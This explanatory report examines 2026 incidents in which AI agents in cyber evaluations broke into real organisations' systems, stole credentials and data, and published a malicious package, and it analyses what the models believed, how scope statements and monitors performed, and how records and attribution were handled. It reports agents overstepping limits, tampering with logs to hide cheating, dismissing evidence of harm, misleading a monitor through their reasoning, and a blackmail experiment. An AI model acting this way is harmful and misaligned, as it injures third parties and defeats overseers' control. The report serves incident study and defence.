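| Research model | 1 | It shut down after 24 hours | Simulated, until the agent recognised a company | The agent stopped |

In July, Anthropic knew of the three later incidents. Only the newest model had stopped, which Anthropic took as a hint that more advanced models respond more appropriately. It warned that three isolated cases could not establish this, and its later experiments gave more reason to doubt it.

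### Irregular's account and the other laboratories

Irregular traces the matching names to a single scenario that several of its customers used. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to anyone, but the real domain was little known and they missed it. A check can also become outdated, because somebody can register the name after the designers choose it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of evaluations, which leaves little time to check again.

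One of OpenAI's models made the same mistake. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up the summer's reports as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

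Opus 4.7 found accounts on the site with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. These accounts may have made the site more confusing for later agents, because they suggested that it belonged to a capture-the-flag (CTF) test.

Irregular writes that the instructions included the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic writes that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because instructions can include addresses without forbidding the agent to look elsewhere.

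Irregular also argues that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because most leading models could easily have exploited such a poorly protected site. This is convincing about capability, but the ease of breaking in does not explain why models tried to in only a few runs.

### Whether the agents thought their targets were simulated

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend). It argued that the models had reason to trust the prompt and therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. This defence works only if the agents held that belief, had fair grounds for it, and attacked because of it. It also assumes that a fault in the harness clears the model of blame.

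Anthropic largely withdrew the defence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). It concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

Five of the seven runs do not fit the defence. Anthropic's researchers paused the Opus 4.7 transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission to enter the system. It thought the most likely explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. The early Opus 4.6 also never described its environment as simulated, though it usually treated the machines as part of the exercise. Only Mythos 5 and the research model claimed to be in a simulation.

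Mythos 5 seems to have been less certain than its reasoning suggests. When researchers questioned it shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next 180 or so actions and was close to zero by the time it published. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described their question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

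The researchers also used interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal state. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a tool detected a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

### Whether they had good grounds

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation, to test whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly interpreted about 1% of them that way.

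This comparison exaggerates the agent's error, because the agent had read a prompt that ruled out internet access and the fresh copies had not. It therefore had a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence differently. Its handling of its own doubts is better evidence of bias. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

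The research model did run such tests, and its evidence was more mixed. Some security certificates were genuine, but a few replies arrived faster than seemed possible over a real connection. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this stage, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Researchers later described this bias to the model and asked whether it had affected its reasoning. The model conceded every time that it had, at least in part, but the wording of the question makes this weaker evidence.

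Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming an environment is simulated whenever they are unsure, partly because they train largely in simulated ones. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application was not real.

### Whether the belief made the difference

Anthropic tested this by editing the evidence in a transcript and replaying the run from that point. For Mythos 5, the replays started just before the model committed to publishing the package. When the edited evidence indicated that the registry was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead with publishing about 45% of the time, as often as it did without that evidence.

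The model did behave differently when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. It never tried to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, however, attacks were no rarer even when the model learned that the target was a real person. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* also reports that the model sometimes recognised an action as harmful and took it anyway.

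The defence fits the research model much better. It stopped in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Without either statement, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, even though they started from the point where it had stopped in July's account. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, and is weak evidence that newer models behave better.

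Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which is unsurprising because the model already believed this. The model did respond to evidence that it lacked permission.

### A fault in the harness and a fault in the model

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and this is hard to dispute. But the open connection was not enough to cause an attack, since most runs in the same environments stayed inside the simulation.

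Sincerely believing that it was in a simulation would not excuse everything an agent did, either. Even in July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. An agent that thinks anything is permitted in a simulation will do harm each time it mistakes the real world for one, and these incidents show that models cannot reliably tell the two apart. The best reading is that the testers failed to contain the agents and that some of the agents also behaved badly.

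Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis, and METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and further transcripts. METR's other work on Anthropic from autumn 2026 cannot replace that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's risk report. A longer METR report in November covered Anthropic's use of AI in research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

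### Experiments on belief and conduct

Before these incidents, researchers were studying how a model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its conduct. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was in a test. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, these figures show a correlation between belief and conduct but don't establish that one caused the other.

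The 2026 results point in the opposite direction. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tests in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model believed that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

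The two sets of results are compatible if a model does what it thinks a test calls for. A model that suspects its ethics are being tested has a reason not to blackmail anyone, and one that believes it is in a hacking exercise has a reason to hack. If so, testers have to consider what kind of test a model thinks it is in, because a model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave better than usual.

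The rates are uncertain because an automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. A fixed test would probably have produced fewer harmful runs. The models were also right that the environment was simulated. A language model wrote the messages from the imaginary people, and they sometimes read that way.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree on whether later models improved through training or through recognising the test. Replays of the real transcripts show uneven progress. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23%. But from the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined.

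An agent's stated belief can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitoring system that uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the research model's transcript, where the monitor detected the harm only because the agent had described it.

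### Stating the scope

Many agents went outside the test partly because nobody had clearly told them not to. Falsely telling an agent that there is no internet makes this worse, because it sets no limit and gives the agent a reason to think that anything it reaches must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, comparing a claim about reality with a statement about permission. When the transcript was left unedited, the model went on to act on the real company's site in about 69% of replays.

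| What the researchers added | Share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A scope statement can also become less effective as a run continues. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came right before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one turn in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The attacks in these incidents often began hundreds of actions after the agent had read its prompt.

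A statement at the start of the prompt can still help, because the reminders reached an agent that had already left its task and had to change course. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain test, adding one sentence to the prompt prevented most of the attacks. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that spelling out the rules of the environment also reduced attempts to cross its limits in Siren, an Anthropic evaluation that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves useful resources just out of bounds. Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

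OpenAI reports the largest effect. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The baseline used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives its research models. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the Codex harness and system prompt could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. At that ratio, a model that compromised outside infrastructure in 20 of 100 baseline runs would do so in fewer than one in 500 runs with the Codex set-up.

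The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the harness at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much the wording contributed. Another passage of the same report attributes a fall of more than a hundredfold to the ChatGPT harness and prompt instead. Both passages describe how far the rate "can drop", which may be the best case. Even a much smaller reduction would justify adding a scope statement to a test, because the statement rules out only solutions that should not count, provided the intended solution lies within scope.

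A prompt may define a test's scope without explaining what agents can do within it. The UK AI Security Institute's prompt in July named the networks in scope and several systems that were not, according to OpenAI. But it did not explain what the agents could do with their internet connection. The institute had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions.

### Tasks the agent cannot finish

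An agent is also more likely to look outside when it cannot finish its task as intended. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, although the benchmark's creators believe a fraction of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. Agents work longer on hard tasks, so the figures cannot separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of time.

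Anthropic's incidents show the same pressure in individual runs. The research model turned to the wider internet after its target shut down, and Opus 4.7 did so after about 1,800 unsuccessful actions. The early Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine during a run that it had already tried to end. When it realised that it could not reach its target, it tried to quit, but a misconfigured harness rejected the command, and it tried seven more times.

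Impossible tasks only partly explain why models try to cross boundaries, as AISI concluded about its own misconfigured prompts, and not every model tries when given one. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data engineering tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate than Mythos 5, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this.

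Giving an agent a legitimate way to give up can greatly change its behavior. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault in the environment prevented it from finishing. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The option therefore seems to work best before the agent has committed to another approach.

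Both Anthropic and the institute now want testers to confirm in advance that a task is solvable. This would not have helped the research model, because its target worked for the first 24 hours. A harness can also monitor the target during the run and stop if the target fails. A capability test needs some tasks that current models can't solve in order to measure progress, so removing every task that no model has solved would be a mistake. A person can show that such a task is possible by solving it first.

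Impossible tasks can also reinforce unwanted behaviour during training. In one case OpenAI describes, a model had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The model explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. The training process rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during part of the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

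Developers can also train models to accept failure. Anthropic has training environments in which the task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only if it stops without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with an early set of these environments and one without them. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of such environments. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic no longer thinks the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

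## Personal and confidential data in evaluation records

Anthropic could replay old incidents and question its models about them because it had kept the transcripts. But transcripts can contain strangers' emails, customer records and passwords. Evaluations can collect this data without anyone deciding to, because a mail tool returns a whole message even if the agent needs only one line, and the harness records all of it.

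### One email and its copies

In the office-assistant test, the team wrote every message in the inbox, so the records should contain nothing about outsiders. But in one run the agent emailed a clerk at a real company. Suppose she replies that she has never heard of the sender and will be in hospital from Thursday, and gives the name and mobile number of a colleague who can help. The records could then contain personal data about both of them.

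The clerk's reply arrives after the run has ended and stays in the mailbox when the team resets the sandbox. In the next run, the agent sees the word "invoice" in the subject line and opens the message. The full text goes into the transcript and the model's next prompt. Harnesses commonly resend the whole conversation with every request, so if the agent needs 30 more steps, the model's provider receives her email 30 times.

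Afterwards, a grading model run by another company reads the transcript. A team member who wonders why the run took so long downloads the transcript to a laptop and pastes the email into a bug report.

| Copy | Who can delete it |
|---|---|
| Message in the mailbox | The team, although the mail provider may have a backup |
| Transcript and its backups | The team |
| Prompts in the model provider's logs | The provider |
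| Input to the grading model | The company that runs that model |
| Laptop download and bug report | The team, if anyone remembers them |
| Published transcript | The team can withdraw it, but not the copies others have downloaded |
| Model trained on the transcript | Nobody can reliably remove a single email |

When developers train a model by rewarding successful runs, they usually train it only on the text it wrote, not on what its tools returned. This offers some protection, but the agent may have copied a colleague's number from a tool's output into its own notes, which are part of the training text. A model is unlikely to memorise a number it has seen once, but developers cannot search the trained model for that number as they could search a log.

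### What the agents took in 2026

The most serious exposure Anthropic found in July came from the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent extracted credentials from a real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic did not say in its July post how many people the rows described. Other AI agents may have created some of the accounts on the site, so the number of rows could differ greatly from the number of people affected.

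In the Mythos 5 run, the malicious package sent a security company's credentials to a collection point that the agent had set up. At least one copy of the credentials therefore existed outside both the company's systems and the transcript.

OpenAI's agents took a larger amount of data, much of it related to their hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that they took four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face and a private 731 MB file from a user's Hugging Face account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking tasks. One agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

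The agents also put some of this material in public datasets. One copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another encrypted a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Casual visitors can't read the archive, but if the agent's transcript contains the key, anyone who has both the transcript and the archive can decrypt it. Agents also uploaded server credentials and database results to a public dataset, and an agent in another run read some of these files.

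According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the only customer assets the agents had accessed were "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". If this is correct, the intrusion exposed much less personal data than its scale suggests. However, this conclusion covers only customers' assets, and Hugging Face had also reported access to some of its own internal datasets. The company found no bulk extraction from its databases on the machines it examined, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a clean result in the logs reviewed does not prove that nothing left the environment.

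### Erasure, confidentiality and rotation

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as the clerk's email. The usual remedy is to erase it, because she can be harmed as long as somebody holds it and might use or leak it.

A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it. If a tester's staff have read a company's private code, the company needs them to keep it confidential even after the file is deleted, because they may remember it. Benchmark solutions also need protection, because once they are public, later models may find them or learn them in training, and the benchmark's creators may have to write new tasks.

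For credentials, the remedy is rotation, which means replacing the credential and making the service reject the old one, so that any remaining copies are useless. Deleting copies without rotation is much less effective, because nobody can be sure of finding them all.

A single database row can contain a customer's name that should be erased, a negotiated price that should be kept secret and a login token that should be rotated. Rotation is the easiest to confirm, because the company can check that the old token no longer works. The company usually has to trust the tester to erase the name and keep the price secret.

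### What the disclosures say about the copies

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Its post does not mention the people described in the database. The company that holds the records would normally have to contact these people, because it knows who they are, but it may need Anthropic's transcripts to learn which rows the agent saw.

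The post also does not say whether Anthropic deleted the rows and credentials from its own records, or what happened to the data at the collection point. In describing its response, OpenAI writes that it began to "preserve and remove" the files its agents had made public at a storage company. This ended public access while keeping the evidence. OpenAI does not say there how long it will keep its copies or who may read them.

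Anthropic promised to publish one "lightly redacted" transcript, from the Mythos 5 run. It withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations, which suggests it did not think redaction alone would be enough.

OpenAI gave the outside reviewers unredacted transcripts, but it could remove non-public information from their published report. It also allowed them only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, a limit meant to protect its intellectual property rather than the third parties whose data was in the transcripts. METR had included more than 100 excerpts in its private report to OpenAI, and it paraphrased some of the rest for publication. Paraphrasing protects details that readers do not need, but it prevents them from checking the exact wording.

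### What data-protection authorities have addressed

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many global technology companies on behalf of the European Union, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December. The Commission is concerned that people who write to a mailbox connected to an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages, but they dropped these plans after the Commission told them that such training breaches the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission also warned against training on health data and other specially protected information unless the companies fully comply with the GDPR.

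The clerk in the example is one of these unsuspecting correspondents, and her email mentions a hospital stay. The statement gives developers a strong reason to keep transcripts from live mailboxes out of their training data. But it is about training models on data from products, so it does not settle whether a test team may keep the clerk's email as evidence.

Spain's data protection authority said in September that it had received its first report of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, an outsider had used the agent to enter an organisation's system, where it altered personal data and viewed invoices. The authority was still reviewing the report. The affected organisation had reported the breach itself, whereas the companies Anthropic contacted in July had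 noticed nothing.

According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. The inquiry falls under the AI Act, not the GDPR, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, so the inquiry may not resolve how personal data in transcripts should be handled.

### Keeping evidence and deleting other people's data

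Deleting transcripts early protects outsiders from further leaks, but it can hide harm that an agent has already done to them. In its review, which began in July, Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April. Deleting transcripts after 60 days would have erased the April runs before anyone looked for them. Even a six-month limit would have erased the record of the January incident that Anthropic found in August.

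Outside investigators need these records too. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to have complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing an incident. Names and other identifying details can be important evidence. To judge whether Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, an investigator has to see the name, web pages and user records that the agent saw. If the team has replaced all of these with placeholders, the investigator cannot tell how real the company looked.

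The tester often holds the best record of what happened to the victim. The law firm Lowenstein warns that this affects whether a victim can show that a breach occurred, when it must notify others and what it can prove in court. A tester that deletes a transcript to protect the victim's customers may also destroy evidence the victim needs.

But keeping a transcript doesn't help anyone until someone reads it. Lowenstein describes retention as a precondition for control, not a control in itself. Until August, Anthropic's copy of the January transcript created a privacy risk without helping the victim.

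A team can reduce the conflict by reviewing each transcript soon after the run, deleting the harmless ones within weeks, and keeping those that show an incident until the investigation and any legal claims are over. This depends on a thorough review, because the team would delete the evidence of any incident it missed. If Anthropic had deleted every transcript that its first search did not flag, it could not have found the January incident later.

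An evaluation team can delete the contents of an agent's actions and keep a short log of each action's time, tool and destination. If the agent had contacted a third party's database, the team could see this in the log and warn the owner. But the team could not tell which rows the agent had read, so the owner might have to notify every customer or guess which ones were affected.

### Storing less and restricting access

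Evaluation designers can keep much of the personal data out of their records by using synthetic data. HarnessRisk contains no real accounts, so its transcripts cannot expose a real customer's mailbox. ClawBench runs on real websites and saves the contents of the request it blocks. In a job application, those contents would include the applicant's personal details, so testers can invent an applicant to avoid storing a real person's details.

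Synthetic data does not keep real data out of evaluation records when an agent finds real data elsewhere. The clerk's reply entered an inbox that had contained only invented messages. Anthropic ran its evaluations on machines that could not access its customers' data. This protected those customers but not the strangers whose systems the agents entered.

A harness can also redact data before storing it. It gives the agent the full message but replaces each email address, phone number or key with a placeholder in the transcript. If the same address always gets the same placeholder, a reviewer can see that the agent wrote to a person whose message it had read, without learning who that person is.

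A filter of this kind would probably catch the phone number in the clerk's email but miss the sentence about the hospital. A language model might recognise that sentence as private, but then another model has to read the email. Neither can find names in an encrypted archive without the key. Redacting the transcript also doesn't remove the copies that the model's provider has already received.

Even a filter with a low error rate can leave a lot of personal data in a large collection. Suppose one in every 1,000 transcripts contains a stranger's phone number and a filter catches 99% of them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and in a collection that size roughly 4,800 numbers would remain. If the team kept an encrypted original for investigators, it would not have erased the data.

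Restricting access limits the damage from whatever remains. METR sorts its data into four levels:

1. published data
2. unpublished results and transcripts from public models
3. data from private models, or with reasoning that the developer normally hides
4. highly sensitive business information, such as how a company trains its models

METR describes these levels in terms of how secret the models and business information are, and does not mention outsiders' personal data. A transcript from a public model could therefore fall into the second level even if it contained the clerk's medical details, and METR tries to make that level easy for its researchers to work with.

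In May 2026, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to contain nothing above the second level, but it accidentally included some third-level data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. METR had switched the service off for a few days because of the attackers, then restored it without noticing the bug. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems.

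A storage time limit also covers data that a filter missed or someone filed at the wrong level, but only where the team has remembered to apply it. In the office-assistant test, a 90-day limit on transcripts would leave the clerk's email in the bug report, on the laptop and in the mailbox, where the agent could open it again in the next run.

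## Tracing an action to its source and assigning responsibility

Suppose the clerk in the office-assistant example forwards the strange email to her company's security officer, who tries to find out who sent it. He can trace the sender's address to a mail provider, but the provider will probably refuse to tell a stranger who holds the account. If he does find the team, its members will recognise their mailbox, but they used it for a hundred runs of the test and must work out which one produced the message. They may then disagree about whether the model's developer, the engineer who left the network open or the manager who approved the test is responsible.

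Attribution means establishing which run, model and organisation caused an observed action. Investigators can do this with good records, but responsibility also depends on what each organisation controlled, what it had agreed to do and what the law requires.

Testers have to work out from transcripts whom their runs affected, while victims have to find out whose test damaged their system or sent them an unwanted message.

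### What hides the source

When several runs share an account, it is hard to tell which run took an action. Many of OpenAI's runs, for example, used the same credential for the package service. Runs that reach the internet through the same gateway also share its public address, which identifies the organisation at best. If the testers rent their machines, the address may identify only the cloud company.

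When an agent uses someone else's credentials, its actions appear to come from that person. OpenAI's agents used tokens that strangers had left in a public dataset, so their requests reached Hugging Face under those strangers' names. The agents also worked through other people's machines. OpenAI reports that one agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for its actions inside Hugging Face. Tracing those connections back would have led an investigator to the Modal customer, who was also a victim.

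Agents can also create new identities, as they did on GitHub in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and leave them for others to use. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token in that test that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. GitHub could have linked both agents' actions to one account, but only the institute's transcripts could show which company's model took each action.

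Tracing an action to the right organisation can still mislead investigators if they don't also identify the workload behind it. On 26 May, about six weeks before the main intrusion in July, OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. These agents belonged to an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has no evidence that their activity was connected to the July attack. If Hugging Face had treated the two as one campaign, it would have dated the start of the attack too early and looked for a link that probably does not exist.

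### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the match

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cyber evaluation and let it continue | |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken control of the package service | |
| 11–13 July | Its agents carry out the attack | The agents move through its production systems |
| 16 July | | It discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
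| 17 July | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert leads it to stop the evaluation | |
| 20 July | It finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | It confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | It discloses that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail before it could identify the attacker. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face correctly suspected a harness built for security research but did not know which model the agents used. It considered a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, and did not mention a developer testing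 its own models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this disclosure as the victim's view, to which OpenAI later added what Hugging Face could not.

OpenAI had identified the evaluation much earlier, when its responders traced the 27 June alert to an ExploitGym run. Even after the unauthorised account was found on 5 July, incident-response leaders did not understand that agents in different runs were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that another internal team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet in May. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

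The alert on 19 July came from agents that had started attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the earlier intrusion. While investigating, the company found the outside storage account where agents had kept files. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, which gave the company a reason to contact Hugging Face again.

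A matching credential is good evidence because two investigators are very unlikely to find the same long random string by chance. A match on a token that a user had published by mistake would have proved less, because anybody could have copied it. OpenAI does not say whether the two replaced credentials were tokens of this kind, only that they made a common incident "possible". Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. Together, the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely.

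Hugging Face still had to correct its attribution, and on 30 July, according to Dubach, it changed what it had written about third parties. In its timeline, as Schneier quotes it, the company now states that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in running the evaluation. A benchmark's name in an attacker's files shows what the agent was working on but not who was running the agent, because any organisation can run a published benchmark.

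### Victims that noticed nothing

Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, so they could not have begun to trace an attack. Anthropic had to identify the victims from the names, addresses and web pages in its transcripts.

The Australian government depended on the tester in the same way when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, and the portal had refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

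ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called this work "an internal evaluation". Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports, in Turkish, that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's models had accessed government websites during "internal training and evaluation". By OpenAI's account, the Medicare case is an evaluation incident, although Kwon's wording leaves some doubt about whether the company was also training the model at the time.

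Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events after the breach from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

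Kwon said the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts. At the hearing on 6 October, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This makes the delay harder to defend, because an organisation that has detected an attack can protect itself while it waits for an explanation. Services Australia did not know that anyone had used the flaw, so it left it open for almost three months.

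The agency's security team also reviewed its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported in its email. A victim needs logs even when the tester comes forward, because the tester's transcript may not show everything that happened on the victim's machines.

Tracing old actions is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing around 50 petabytes of data, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Monitoring during a run can be much faster. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says new real-time monitoring allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

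### What would make an action traceable

Each run needs its own identity. In the office-assistant test, the team could create a separate mailbox and cloud key for every run, so the sender's address on the clerk's email would identify the run. Where that is impractical, the gateway can give each run its own public address or record which run opened each connection. The harness has to assign these identities outside the sandbox, because an agent that could choose its own label could choose a false one.

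Testers can publish the addresses their traffic comes from, as some search engines do for their web crawlers, so that a company that finds one in its logs can look up whose it is. Such a list would not have identified the traffic that OpenAI's agents sent through Modal. But if OpenAI had published the network name that Hugging Face found as belonging to its test systems, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the name.

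The list should include a contact point where somebody can stop a run at any hour. Testers also need a way to find the right person at an organisation their agent has affected. Australia's experience suggests that messaging a general inbox is not enough, and that testers should phone or write to several people until somebody confirms receipt.

Logs are reliable evidence only if the agent cannot change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors used. But on 19 July, agents read stored credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which brought them close to the systems monitoring them. A safer log service runs outside the test environment, accepts new entries from the harness but no changes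 to old ones, and should use an account whose credentials are not in any store the agent might reach.

Finally, the testers need to know what set-up each run used. SC Media, in a commentary on testing contracts, proposes a dated record that a tester keeps for every run. For the office-assistant test, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 37, 10:02 to 10:19 | Which run was active when the email went out |
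| Model and safeguards | The model's exact version, with no extra filters | Whether the same model made the mistake in other runs |
| Harness version | The version of the mail tool and set-up script | Which other runs had the same fault |
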